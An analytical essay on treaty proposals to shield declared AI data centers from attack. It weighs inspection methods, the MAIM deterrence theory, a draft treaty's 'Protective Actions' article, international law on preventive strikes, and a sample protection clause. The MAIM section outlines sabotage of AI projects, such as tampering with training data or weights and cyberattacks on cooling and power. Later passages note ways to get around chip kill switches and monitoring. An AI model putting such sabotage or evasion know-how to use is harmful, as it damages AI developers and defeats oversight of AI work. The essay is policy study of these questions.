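*Records of workloads.* The operator could log what every chip does, and inspectors could check whether the entries account for all the site's chip-hours. The army's share of the 100-megawatt site is about 69,000 chip-hours a day out of 1.7 million. If inspectors required records for 99 percent of the total, the army's work would not fit in the unrecorded 1 percent, though it could still be logged under a false label.

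Inspectors could expose the false label by rerunning a sample of the logged jobs and comparing the results. They would need the original inputs, and inputs such as aerial photographs of artillery positions would strongly suggest a military customer. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes fingerprinting all data that enter or leave a cluster, which would produce raw evidence for such checks. The method does not find undeclared chips or determine whether a job is allowed.

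Rerunning is the only one of these technical methods that checks the content of the work. Ordinary auditing might better establish who the customer is, since contracts, payments and technical support all leave traces. Scher and Thiergart also expect interviews and whistleblower programs to be effective for verifying a wide range of claims. An engineer who has spent a year helping an army unit would know more about that work than a power meter could show.

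*Bans on mixed sites.* Scher and colleagues want states to avoid keeping AI chips alongside unrelated non-AI computers, because mixing them might make verification harder. They concede that such mixing is common and that separating the machines might cause more trouble than monitoring mixed sites. If a ban also moved hospital records and banking systems out of a protected site, fewer civilians would depend on the building from hour to hour, and an attacker would have less harm to weigh under the proportionality rule. A ban on only military computers would avoid this problem.

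### What the checks would expose

Rerunning a company's jobs could expose its models, methods and customers' data, and companies would least want inspectors from a rival state to see these. Under the draft, American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve larger permitted training runs in person. The draft forbids them to take data away and limits what they may copy, but they could still remember a good deal of what they see.

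Scher and Thiergart propose rerunning jobs in a data center that all parties trust not to leak, though they call this "a tall order". Alternatively, a tamper-resistant processor attached to each AI chip could compare the chip's memory with the declared job and report only whether they match. Scher and Thiergart thought one version could be ready to retrofit to existing chips after less than two years of design and testing. Such a device would protect trade secrets much better than an inspector reading code, but it would be less useful for detecting military work, because the same declared program could process military and civilian images. Confidential computing, which lets only approved code run without giving either side access to the other's data, has the same weakness.

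Proving that a site is civilian therefore requires more disclosure than proving that it is keeping to a training limit. An owner who refuses to name a customer may be protecting a drug company's research or an army's targeting system, and an inspector can't tell which from the refusal.

For sensitive sites, the draft would allow more automated checks and less physical access for foreign inspectors, partly because armies and intelligence agencies may not want any monitoring at all. This seems sensible for a rule that only limits training. But if those sites also had immunity from attack, armies would want all their computing in that category, so immunity would have to be limited to sites that accept the full checks.

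The burden looks lightest for a site that trains models for one company under a high training limit. It has no outside customers to expose, and resident inspectors could watch a few very large jobs instead of thousands of small ones. A site that sells computing to anyone would have to show much more, and some doubt would probably remain. The Oxford report on verification was optimistic about checking rules on AI work, but a promise to keep military work out is more demanding.

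### Treating AI data centers as military facilities

Some people would give up trying to show that these sites are civilian. Scher and colleagues do not require data centers to be away from cities in their draft, partly because many are already near them, but they say other agreements "might prefer to treat AI data centers as military facilities" because of the grave security threats they could pose. Given this wording, "proscribe" in the version on the website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies was almost certainly a slip. That would remove the closest thing to a published pledge not to attack AI data centers.

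The case for military treatment is stronger than the single sentence in the draft suggests. If advanced AI would give a country a decisive military advantage, the site that trains it somewhat resembles an arms factory, whoever owns it. Armed forces already get general models through commercial contracts. Military treatment would also spare inspectors the nearly impossible job of separating military users from civilian ones, and it would give governments a reason to keep the sites away from cities.

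A grave security threat does not make something a military objective. A dangerous laboratory with no connection to any army remains a civilian object. The label "military facility" could mean only that a government guards the site and controls who enters it. But a rival could cite the label as an admission that the government intended the site for military use, even if 96 of its 100 megawatts served banks and hospitals.

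The label would also fit badly with the rest of the draft, which lets companies keep their data centers and continue running permitted models for the public. A country that served its citizens from officially military buildings would have trouble explaining how it kept civilians and military objectives apart. Governments could limit the label to sites that train the most capable models, but protected status would then cover the data centers that serve the public and leave out the ones whose products rival governments fear most.

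## Threats to destroy data centers as a form of deterrence

The fifth premise of the case for protected status is that states would stop attacking or threatening to attack declared data centers. Some of the best-known plans for controlling advanced AI depend on such threats. Even the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, which would require states to declare their data centers, allows its members to bomb the data centers of a state that tries to build superintelligence.

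### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) set out the best-known version of deterrence by threat of sabotage, in which a state dissuades a rival from seeking decisive AI superiority by threatening to disable or destroy its data centers. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower dared to launch a nuclear attack because the other could still destroy it in return. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

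The argument starts from a rival's position. Suppose the United States is close to building superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly every mental task. If it keeps control of the system, it may soon invent weapons that defeat China's nuclear deterrent, for instance by locating its submarines and mobile missile launchers. If it loses control, the system threatens everyone, including China. Either way, China's survival is in danger, so it has a reason to stop the project before it is finished. The United States would reason the same way about a Chinese project.

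Hendrycks and colleagues think the rival would probably succeed, because large AI projects are easy to sabotage. Nobody can currently defend an above-ground data center against hypersonic missiles. Burying one would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction, could raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and would still leave the project vulnerable to hackers and disloyal employees. They conclude that any state seeking an AI monopoly must expect a rival to disable its project, and that the leading powers are already in this position without having signed any agreement.

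As evidence that leaders think this way, they cite the philosopher Bertrand Russell's proposal for preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union and American discussions in the early 1960s about crippling China's nuclear program. Neither attack took place. The cases show that fear of a rival's breakthrough leads people to consider a strike, but the theory needs stronger evidence than that.

The paper's example of an escalation ladder has five rungs:

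1. Spies read an AI developer's messages and break into its employees' devices.
2. Hackers or insiders secretly tamper with the training data, the model's weights or the chips, so that the finished model is disappointing and nobody is sure why.
3. Open cyberattacks disable a data center's cooling or a nearby power plant.
4. Missiles or bombs hit the data center or its power plant.
5. The attacker strikes many data centers at once, or threatens things that have nothing to do with AI.

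The paper calls physical strikes "likely unnecessary" and denies advocating them. It compares its position to that of analysts who described mutual assured destruction without wanting a nuclear war. The comparison is fair up to a point, but the paper also gives policy advice. It urges states to expand their ability to sabotage AI projects by hacking, and proposes measuring progress by counting the unpatched software flaws that could disable a major project.

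Other advice is that states should agree not to fortify data centers, as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defenses. States should also build data centers far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people, and let rivals inspect them, possibly using AI inspectors that report only whether a site is following the rules. A rival has less reason to attack a data center if it can tell that the site runs an ordinary consumer service.

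Protected status would require almost the same physical arrangement. Under MAIM, a state leaves a site exposed so that rivals can bomb it, whereas under protected status it could do so because bombing the site would be prohibited. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to give rivals the leverage to demand inspections. A promise of immunity would give up part of that leverage but offer states a different incentive to admit inspectors.

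### Whether the threat would work

If the threat is a poor deterrent, a promise not to carry it out costs little. Critics have attacked it on several grounds.

Soon after the paper appeared, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American research institute, questioned the comparison with MAD. They pointed out that MAD deters an attack with the prospect of retaliation, while MAIM would have a state attack first to stop a rival from developing an AI system. A government can wait to see whether nuclear missiles are coming, but under MAIM it has to use intelligence about a training run to decide whether to start a conflict.

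Several critics doubt that governments would know when to act. Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, argued in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that intelligence agencies could miss real progress or mistake ordinary work for a breakthrough. David Abecassis, who later helped write the draft agreement, argued in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that the red lines would have to be clearer and come earlier, so that states had time to respond. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) also finds the red lines unclear, and warns that a lead of only a few months could provoke strikes on AI infrastructure.

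*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI developers became much better at keeping out hackers and saboteurs, deterrence would depend only on threats of missile strikes. The paper regards this as dangerously unstable, since a state would have to choose between bombing its rival and doing nothing.

The threat of missile strikes may also be hard to believe. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) acknowledges that states have often started preventive wars when they feared that a rival would gain a decisive advantage, but gives reasons to doubt that they would do so over AI. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it exists. The two leading AI powers, the United States and China, also have nuclear weapons. Russia's nuclear weapons did not stop Ukraine from bombing Yandex's supercomputers in October 2026, but Russia and Ukraine had been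 at war for years. Bombing a data center in Nevada or Inner Mongolia in peacetime would be a far bigger step.

Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered their critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). Much of the original paper also argues that the alternatives to deterrence are worse. Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary pause because armies want the capabilities that would trigger it, and because "without the threat of force, treaties will be reneged". They reject an American crash program to build superintelligence because China could see the site by satellite and would not wait for the program to succeed. To address unclear red lines, they want governments to explain in advance what they would do at each stage of escalation. They see the standoff as temporary and expect inspections to replace much of the spying.

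This reply is stronger for hacking than for bombing. States can already sabotage one another's AI projects in secret with fairly little risk of war, whatever anyone publishes about deterrence. The critics' doubts about nuclear-armed rivals apply mostly to the fourth and fifth rungs. A promise not to bomb declared data centers would therefore give up the least believable part of the threat, but also the part that remains if hacking fails.

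### Protective Actions in the draft agreement

Article XII of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues contains this kind of threat. A member may take "Protective Actions" if there is credible evidence that a state or anyone else, whether or not they belong to the agreement, is breaking its rules in order to develop or deploy superintelligence, or imminently intends to. The member may sabotage the project by hacking, seize chips, or use military force to disable or destroy the hardware. One member can decide to act alone, or the agreement's Executive Council, initially the United States and China, can recommend action after finding a violation.

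The article has several safeguards:

- Protective Actions are a last resort. Members must first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council, except in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations".
- The actions must be necessary and proportionate, and members may not use them as a pretext for seizing territory or changing a government.
- The member must publish a statement that gives its purpose, the activities and assets it is targeting, and the conditions under which it will stop. It may delay the statement for security reasons.
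- The Executive Council reviews every action, and can impose sanctions or other penalties if it finds that the action was unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted.

The other members agree not to treat a proper Protective Action as aggression, and not to respond with reprisals, sanctions or force. A state that bombed a data center under Article XII would therefore expect the owner not to retaliate. A state that leaves the agreement gives up its protection against misuse of Protective Actions but can still be a target.

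The draft's safeguards are weaker than they look. It justifies early action on the grounds that the danger develops quickly, so a government could call almost any case time-sensitive. The Council reviews an action only after it has begun, when the chips may already have been destroyed. If the Council's two founding members both had to agree on a finding, either could block a finding against itself. Members must limit harm to civilians only "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements", whereas the ordinary rule of proportionality makes no exception for mission requirements.

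The version on the If Anyone Builds It website is nearly identical, and the differences don't affect who may attack or when. It uses "shall" for many of the duties that the paper states in the present tense, and it has the Council report its reviews to a conference of all the parties, which would give smaller states some view of what the two founders had done. It also has an international agency certify that the danger has passed, whereas the paper refers only to the coalition. The website calls this agency ISIA in two places and AIAI in a third, presumably a leftover from an earlier draft.

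Scher and colleagues say that similar agreements often leave the threat of force unstated. They state it because they regard deterrence as central to their proposed agreement, and because an explicit article can limit what members do. They cite as precedents the 2025 strikes on Iran's nuclear sites and the American and British bombing of Iraq in 1998, after Iraq had obstructed weapons inspectors. These cases show that states use force in this way, but they are weak evidence that the law permits it, because the Security Council authorized neither campaign.

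### What the UN Charter says about preventive strikes

Before an armed conflict begins, the law on the use of force governs threats to attack a data center. In the Lieber Institute article *Attacking Big Data*, law professors Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen recognize only three exceptions to the UN Charter's ban on force: consent by the state where the force is used, authorization by the Security Council, and self-defense against an armed attack that is under way or imminent. They consider whether the United States could invoke self-defense against China's AI development, and conclude that developing AI is extremely unlikely to count as an imminent armed attack.

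Lawyers have long disagreed about how early a state may act in self-defense. The majority view in the Tallinn Manual 2.0 is that a state may strike at its last chance to defend itself effectively, even if the enemy's attack is some time away, but only if the enemy is clearly committed to attacking. This standard helps supporters of MAIM the most, because they can argue that nobody could defend against a finished superintelligence. But a state that is training a model has usually not decided to attack anyone. When Israel used a similar argument to justify bombing Iraq's reactor in 1981, the Security Council unanimously condemned the strike.

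Article XII of the draft agreement invokes self-defense, but consent might be a better legal basis for attacks. A state that ratified the agreement would have accepted in advance that others could destroy its chips if it broke the rules. The African Union's founding treaty similarly gives the organization a right to intervene in a member state in cases of genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. Lawyers dispute whether such consent remains valid if the government objects at the time of the attack. The UN Charter also prevails over other treaties that conflict with it. States outside the agreement would not have consented, although the draft would allow attacks on them too.

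The Security Council could authorize a strike on a third country's data center, but realistically not on an American or Chinese one, because both countries have a veto.

Hacking is easier to justify. According to the Lieber Institute article, most cyber sabotage, including secretly corrupting training data, falls short of a use of force. It might still be illegal interference in another country's affairs if it aimed to coerce the government, which depends on the case. The lower rungs of the MAIM ladder may therefore be lawful in peacetime, but the fourth almost never is.

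### When a threat is itself unlawful

The main authority on threats of force is the International Court of Justice's 1996 advisory opinion, *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons*. The opinion does not bind states, but lawyers give it a lot of weight. In paragraph 47, the Court finds that a state's declared readiness to use force is an unlawful threat if the use itself would be unlawful. One of the Court's examples is a threat meant to make another state follow, or not follow, a certain political or economic path. A threat to destroy a data center unless a state stops an AI project closely fits that example.

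In paragraph 78 of its 1996 Nuclear Weapons advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice says that if a planned use of weapons would violate the law of armed conflict, a threat to use them in that way would also violate it. It is less certain that this holds as a general rule, because the treaties ban only particular threats, such as threats of violence meant mainly to terrorize civilians. States that wanted to forbid threats against protected data centers would do better to ban them explicitly.

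The Court did not rule that a policy of nuclear deterrence is unlawful, and merely possessing missiles that can reach a data center is not a threat. MAIM might stay within the law if governments said nothing about their readiness to sabotage. But Hendrycks and colleagues want each side's readiness to be common knowledge, so that nobody misreads an attack and overreacts. Following that advice would make the standoff safer, but it would also bring an undeclared capability much closer to a declared threat.

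A government would probably appeal to another part of the opinion, where the Court could not decide whether using nuclear weapons would be lawful in an extreme case of self-defense, when a state's survival was at stake. MAIM is built on the claim that survival is at stake. But the Court was discussing self-defense, and a state can rely on that right only when it faces an armed attack.

Even a strike that the Charter allowed would have to comply with the law of armed conflict, which would apply from the first missile. The Court has confirmed that force used in self-defense must comply with that law. The attacker would have to show that the data center was a military objective. The 70,000-chip site that trains only commercial models does not become one merely because its next model could change the balance of power. The attacker would have a better case if the government planned to use that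 model to design or run weapons. Ordinary law therefore already forbids many of the strikes threatened under MAIM and Article XII, both because they would be preventive and because their targets would be civilian.

### Why immunity and the threat conflict

Suppose the United States and China sign an AI agreement that includes protected status, and the United States declares the 70,000-chip site. China then threatens to destroy it if the owner starts a forbidden training run.

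China could feasibly destroy a declared American data center, because the declaration gives its location and the agreement keeps it exposed. But the threat deters the United States only if it believes China would carry it out. Immunity makes the strike indisputably illegal, so China could attack only by breaking its promise, and under the Court's reasoning it could not lawfully announce that it was ready to do so. The threat therefore works only if the United States doubts the promise, in which case the site has no real protection and the United States has as much reason to hide its next data center as it had before.

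Although nuclear powers live with similar contradictions, a government would undermine protected status if it publicly promised a data center immunity while keeping missiles aimed at it as a deterrent. Protected status is meant to persuade a state that it can safely build in the open, and intelligence agencies would notice the missiles. The parties therefore have to decide the consequences of a violation. They could replace strikes with other penalties, allow strikes only to enforce the agreement, allow them only after a joint finding of a violation, or replace them with a shutdown that destroys nothing.

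### Full immunity with other penalties

The simplest solution is to forbid all attacks on declared sites and punish violations with sanctions, a ban on new chips, or the loss of permission to run models. This gives owners the clearest assurance of protection and fits easily with the UN Charter.

Sanctions usually take months or years to hurt, but the site could reach the draft's limit on training runs in about four hours, and a run 100 times larger would take about 17 days. Scher and colleagues admit that sanctions did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

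*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains with a simple model why late penalties may not work in a race to build AI as capable as people. It starts with nuclear deterrence. A state gains from striking first only if victory is worth more than

V = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

Here I is the cost of attacking, D is the damage the enemy would do in return, and π is the chance that the first strike disarms the enemy. If I is 1, D is 100 and π is one half, victory has to be worth more than 102 to justify an attack. If π is only one in ten, victory has to be worth more than 910, so almost nobody would attack. The paper assumes that the winner of an AI race would be so dominant that its rivals could not retaliate. Setting D to zero lowers the first threshold from 102 to 2, so even a modest prize would justify an attack.

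That assumption is extreme, because a country with the best AI would still need customers and would still be within range of nuclear missiles, at least for a while. But the model suggests that a penalty has to take effect before the forbidden project is finished. Full immunity suits an agreement under which cheating takes a long time, for instance because states have few chips or have destroyed most of them. It is a poor fit for an agreement that leaves 70,000 chips running in one place.

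Full immunity might also be a promise that no government would keep in the worst case. Scher and colleagues write that "no agreement can prevent a party from taking protective actions that they deem necessary". A treaty clause would not stop a president who believed that a rival would control the world in two weeks. The promise could still matter when leaders are frightened but unsure, which is far more common.

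### Immunity with an exception for enforcement

The parties could instead protect the sites in every war except one fought to enforce the AI agreement. If the United States and China fought over Taiwan, neither would be allowed to bomb the other's declared data centers, but either could still bomb them to stop a forbidden training run.

This compromise keeps most of what both proposals want, and for most owners an ordinary war is probably the more likely danger. But the exception would be easiest to abuse in that kind of war. Inspectors might have to leave, and each government would suspect the other of using the fighting as cover for a forbidden project. Each would also have strong military reasons to destroy the other's computing. Between March and July, Iran changed its explanation for attacking Amazon, and a treaty exception would give an attacker a better excuse than either of Iran's.

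The parties could rule out enforcement strikes between states that are already at war with each other, or allow them only if the accusation came before the fighting. A state that wanted to cheat could then wait for a war or start a small one. An exception for enforcement strikes also would not make them lawful under the UN Charter. The attacker would still need the owner's consent, Security Council authorization, or a convincing claim of self-defense.

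### Immunity until a collective finding of breach

Alternatively, immunity could end only when a joint body finds that the owner has broken the agreement. Similarly, a committee can remove a museum or monument from the 1999 cultural property list. Under this rule, no state could declare an exception on its own, and a state that made a false accusation would lose time and credibility.

The Executive Council has to be able to rule against its most powerful members. If it contained only the United States and China and needed both votes, the accused could always block a ruling against it. If the accused lost its vote, the accuser would decide alone. The Council would need other members whose judgment both governments accepted, and both would find it hard to let, say, Brazil and Switzerland decide whether their largest AI sites could be bombed.

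The body also has to act quickly. Under the draft, a state has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. If the Council then orders an inspection, the state has another 24 hours to let the inspectors in. A state could therefore keep inspectors out for about six days, plus the time the Council takes to deliberate. That leaves time to stop the 17-day run, but a run ten times over the limit would finish in 40 hours. Resident inspectors would make the process much shorter, because they could report a violation on the day it began.

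A finding would end the site's special protection but would not by itself make it a lawful target, because a data center that did no military work would still be a civilian object. If negotiators wanted the finding to permit a strike, the treaty would have to set aside the ban on attacking civilian objects among its members, and other states might well object to that. A finding fits better with penalties other than attack.

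### A shutdown instead of a strike

The last option bans physical attacks but allows the other parties to turn a site off. Hendrycks and colleagues prefer hacking to bombing and mention joint off-switches as a way to make the standoff more stable. The draft agreement would let the Executive Council disable chips remotely if it could not verify their compliance. Scher and colleagues also suggest that the United States and China could install kill switches in each other's chip clusters, so that if one left the agreement, the other could permanently shut down its clusters.

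A switch of this kind is very different from a right to hack. If the parties allowed cyberattacks on protected sites, owners would have to leave their security weak so that rivals could get in, and criminals and other governments would use the same flaws. Owners would more likely repair the flaws. Rivals would then have only missiles left, as *Against racing to AGI* anticipates, and this clause would forbid those. Cyberattacks can also damage chips by disabling the cooling, or cut off a town's electricity by hitting a power plant. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026), a model of how states compete over AI, lists electricity, water, chips, data and skilled workers among the resources that a rival might try to degrade. A clause that protected only the building would leave most of these open to attack.

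An agreed switch avoids these problems because the owner has installed it and consented to its use. It need not damage anything, and if the parties turned off only the forbidden run, the owner could resume permitted work the next day. Few people outside a site that only trains models would notice a shutdown, but a site that also serves hospitals would need a way to keep those services running.

The two governments would have to settle who controls the off switch. If China could turn off American clusters without American consent, it would do so on the first day of a war, and the switch would be a better weapon than a missile. If both governments had to agree, the owner's government could refuse. Both might accept a switch that a third party controlled, or one that worked automatically when sensors detected a forbidden run.

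*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) discusses automatic devices of this sort, including a switch that would cut power to military data centers if their owner broke a commitment. A state could get around the switch by building new AI systems without one. The parties could agree that the discovery of such a system would trigger the switches on the old ones, but this would work only if someone discovered it. Each side would also push for triggers that it secretly knew how to fool. Scher and colleagues think that current technology for monitoring chips remotely probably has security holes that would let owners bypass it, so their draft starts with on-site inspectors.

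For now, the closest thing to a trustworthy switch is a resident inspector with the authority to have the power cut. The owner's guards could stop the inspector, but everyone would see the violation, and early enough for other governments to respond. A government that feared for its survival would still consider a missile strike. But if the parties can stop a forbidden run without an attack, they have much less reason to keep threatening one, which makes the fifth premise easier to believe.

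## What a protection clause would have to say, and who would sign it

If inspectors can stop a forbidden training run by cutting a site's power, the parties to an AI agreement have less to lose by promising not to bomb the site. No government has proposed a clause with this promise. The draft below is an illustration drawn mostly from older treaties. It assumes an agreement under which an international agency already keeps inspectors inside large data centers.

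### A draft

1. Each party declares to the agency every data center on its territory whose AI equipment can draw 10 megawatts or more.
2. The declaration gives the site's boundaries, owner, power supply and number of chips. The agency publishes the boundaries and keeps the rest confidential.
3. Armed forces may not own or rent computers at the site, whichever state they serve.
4. The host keeps new military objectives at least 2 kilometers from the site.
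5. The host may defend the site only with short-range weapons, and only against attacks on the site itself.
6. Once its inspectors have confirmed the declaration, the agency lists the site and issues it a sign.
7. No party may attack a listed site, damage or disable it by hacking, or help anyone else to do so. The ban covers power and cooling equipment that serves only that site.
8. A panel of states with no part in the dispute rules on accusations of military use. If it finds such use, the host has 72 hours to end it. If the host fails, the site loses its listing and keeps only the protection of ordinary law.
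9. If the owner starts a forbidden training run, the inspectors cut the power at once.
10. No party may attack a listed site as a reprisal. A party that attacks one must switch off as much of its own computing as it destroyed.
11. The clause protects a site whoever owns it, and whether its host is neutral or at war.
12. A state outside the agreement has the same rights if it accepts the same duties, including inspection.
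13. A party that withdraws during a war remains bound until the war ends.

### Which sites, and what a state declares

The threshold determines how many buildings become immune. Scher and colleagues would register any cluster above 16 H100 chips, but 16 chips draw only about 22 kilowatts and could sit in an office server room. Protecting every such cluster would put thousands of ordinary buildings off limits to attack, and few air forces would accept that. A threshold of a gigawatt would protect only a few campuses and leave an enemy plenty of other large sites to bomb. The draft's 10 megawatts is roughly the size above which satellites reliably find data centers, so declaring most of the sites it covers would reveal little. Chips will probably do more computing per megawatt each year, so the parties would have to revise the threshold regularly, or a site just below it could become very powerful.

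The declaration has to be more exact than the lists that India and Pakistan exchange, and the IAEA's methods are a better model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests adapting the agency's practice of checking the design of nuclear plants, so that owners cannot build data centers with hidden rooms for undeclared chips. It also suggests asking suppliers for their records, since data centers need many specialized parts besides chips. But a detailed declaration could leak, and an enemy who knew which transformer feeds the site could easily shut it down, so the agency should publish only the site's boundaries.

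The draft's rule on permitted uses is the separate-sites rule, which bars the army's computers from listed sites but still lets a soldier use a public chatbot. The pledge behind the rule resembles the one states make for monuments on the 1999 cultural property list. The rule is most likely to fail late in a long war, when a government short of computing power could take over a listed site.

### Distance, air defense and signs

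The distance rule in the 1954 cultural register was so strict that it excluded most historic city centers. Article 56 is too weak, because it only requires states to try to keep military objectives away. A fixed distance for new military objectives is easier to check, and it lets existing data centers qualify where they are. The 2 kilometers in the draft is a guess. According to Just Security, a drone reportedly damaged the Amazon site in Bahrain by hitting something nearby. The rule might have helped there, but nobody has said what the target was. The obvious way around the rule is to build a data center next to an existing base, so inspectors would have to refuse to list new sites within the same distance of one.

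Hendrycks and colleagues want states to leave data centers undefended so that threats against them stay believable. A promise of immunity would remove that reason, and a host would have good grounds for some defense, because drones go astray and armed groups don't sign treaties. Article 56 allows guards whose weapons can only repel attacks on the installation. Guns and short-range missiles for use against drones would mostly fit that description. A long-range missile battery would not, since it could protect half a province, and an enemy planning an air campaign would have to destroy it. Even a short-range battery can shoot at passing aircraft, which would give the enemy a reason to attack the battery.

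A sign painted on the roof adds little to a published list, although it might help a drone operator tell two similar buildings apart. The three orange circles that mark dams and nuclear power stations would be the wrong sign, because the Protocol reserves them for those installations.

Hackers see network addresses, not roofs, so a digital sign could be more useful to them than a physical one. The ICRC has been studying a digital sign for hospitals and humanitarian organizations since 2020. Its *Modern Warfare; Timeless Emblems* explains that the ICRC chose the Authentic Digital Emblem design after nearly four years of consultations. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet, began work on digital emblems in July 2025. The Order of Malta's *Global Launch of the Digital Emblem Project, Phase II* (2026) reports that the ICRC launched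 the project's second phase in Geneva on July 9.

Two ICRC advisers, D'Cunha and Vignati (2026), write in *IHL's lighthouse navigating towards a digital emblem* that the technology behind the emblem could later carry other protective signs, including the one for dangerous forces. A digital sign would not change the underlying rules, so a data center could use one only after some other agreement had made it immune. They also want hackers to be able to check for the emblem without revealing themselves. A data center's sign would need the same feature, because attackers who had to reveal themselves would not check.

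The ICRC's design and the draft clause conflict over who issues the sign. D'Cunha and Vignati want no central body in control, so that each state can decide when its own hospitals use the emblem. Under the clause, a listed data center is immune because inspectors have confirmed its declaration, so the agency would have to issue the sign and be able to cancel it. If states issued it, one could put it on a military server. The ICRC (2022) identified such false marking as a risk of its own project, and added that a marked system might attract attacks from less sophisticated hackers.

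Adding commercial data centers could also hurt the hospitals. Heise's *DIEM* reports that the standards body postponed the work at an earlier meeting in Dublin because participants disagreed about how narrow the group of beneficiaries should be. Including AI companies would widen that group a great deal.

### Breach, warning and reprisals

The enemy could judge whether a site has broken the rules, as navies do with hospital ships, but it could not get into the building, and in a crisis it would tend to believe the worst. Resident inspectors can establish the facts, but a ruling that exposes a site to attack needs more political weight than an inspector has. The draft therefore gives the ruling to a panel of uninvolved states, modeled on the committee that runs the 1999 cultural property list. The United States and China might refuse to be judged by such a panel. To lower the stakes, the draft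 lets a ruling do no more than return a site to ordinary law, as happens to a demilitarized zone under Article 60 after a material breach.

The warning requirement comes from the rules on hospital ships. The Protocol has a similar rule for civil defense organizations, such as rescue and firefighting services, which lose protection only after ignoring a warning. A seventy-two-hour warning gives an army enough time to copy even a large archive of images to another site. The army could also return the following week, so the parties might allow a host only one warning a year.

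The same 72 hours would be far too long to wait in a case of forbidden training. At the rate Scher and colleagues use for their limit, 70,000 chips could do 18 times the permitted amount of training in that time, so the draft has inspectors cut the power first and hear the owner's explanation afterward.

Article 56 already bans reprisals against dams and nuclear stations, and the draft copies the ban. But this leaves the victim of an attack with few lawful ways to respond. Israel never paid the compensation that the Security Council said Iraq was entitled to after the bombing of the Osirak reactor. Under an agreement that monitors chips, the attacker could instead lose the use of some of its own chips. If it destroyed 70,000, it would have to switch off 70,000 until the victim had replaced its losses. No treaty seems to contain such a penalty, and an attacker at war would probably refuse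 to comply until the fighting ended.

### Neutral hosts, foreign owners and outsiders

A large data center often stands in one country and belongs to a company from another. According to The Intercept, Iran labeled sites belonging to Microsoft, Google and other companies "Enemy Technology Infrastructure", making the owner's nationality part of the case for attacking them. UNIDIR warns that such strikes can spread a conflict beyond its original borders.

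The host country should make the declaration, because it controls the land and can admit inspectors. It has less control over a foreign company's contracts, so it would have to make the ban on military tenants a condition of the operating license. SMEX similarly thinks that governments, operators and the companies that lease space are all responsible for precautions. A host that depends on the owner's country for its defense might still ignore a violation when that country's army becomes a tenant.

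A clause covering neutral hosts could build on a 1907 Hague Convention, under which a neutral state need not stop the warring sides from using its telegraph and telephone equipment, as long as it treats them alike. It is unclear whether this rule extends to a computer that selects targets. The draft avoids the question by keeping every army out of listed sites.

An enemy may also capture a site without damaging it. The Protocol forbids an occupying power from diverting civil defense buildings to other uses if that would harm civilians. Negotiators could write a similar rule to keep the occupier's army out of a listed data center and allow inspectors to stay.

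States outside the agreement could get nothing, or they could get immunity in exchange for the same duties. The Geneva Conventions take the second approach, requiring their parties to follow the rules toward any non-party that accepts and applies them. This works only if the outsider wants the deal. A promise between the United States and China would not have stopped Iran's drones from hitting targets in the Gulf, and a state that has no large data centers has little reason to spare those in other countries.

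### Four legal vehicles

A state that wanted to act quickly could not use Article 56(6) of the Protocol to protect a data center directly. The paragraph urges states to make further agreements, but it covers objects containing dangerous forces, and a data center is not one. At most, two parties could agree on extra protection for a nuclear power station and draw the zone widely enough to include the data center beside it. The Protocol's membership is very wide, and the Dutch Treaty Database's *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* records Andorra as joining in June 2025. The United States is not a party, so it could not make such an agreement under the Protocol.

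Negotiators could instead write a new protocol to the Geneva Conventions, open to every state. Only a protocol like this might eventually bind the states most likely to send drones at someone else's data center. The United States is open to some new protocols, since it joined the 2005 one that created an additional emblem. Some updates have also been fairly easy. In the 1970s, according to Swissinfo, states introduced a flashing blue light for medical aircraft at night and put its technical details in an annex to Additional Protocol I. But a new class of immune buildings is a much bigger request than a light that identifies aircraft already immune, and the United States has refused Article 56 of that protocol for decades.

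States also have a forum for discussing military use of civilian systems. The ICRC's *Upholding IHL protections against the risks of ICT activities in armed conflict* (2026) describes a workstream, one of seven in a global initiative, on reducing the risks of such use. The workstream is meant to produce guidance on existing law, so it could help define "military use" for a clause but could not create the immunity.

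A two-state list would be faster. India and Pakistan's treaty needed only three articles, and their leaders made the promise publicly years before it took effect. Digital Watch's *Law, Tech, Humanity, and Trust* lists unilateral declarations and special agreements between warring parties as ways to give the digital emblem legal force, and Washington and Beijing could use either for data centers without waiting for other states. But a list alone wouldn't provide for inspections, which are the reason to put this promise in an AI agreement.

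The fourth vehicle is a chapter of an AI agreement. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues already has most of the institutions the chapter would need, including a chip registry, inspectors and a council. The chapter would have to override the draft's article on Protective Actions, which permits military strikes on AI projects. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist, and the immunity would end if the agreement did. The draft protection clause therefore borrows another rule from the Geneva Conventions, under which a withdrawal that a state announces during a war takes effect only after peace.

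The vehicles could be combined. Scher and colleagues propose reaching their agreement in stages, and a two-state list of the largest sites would be a reasonable early stage, with inspectors added later.

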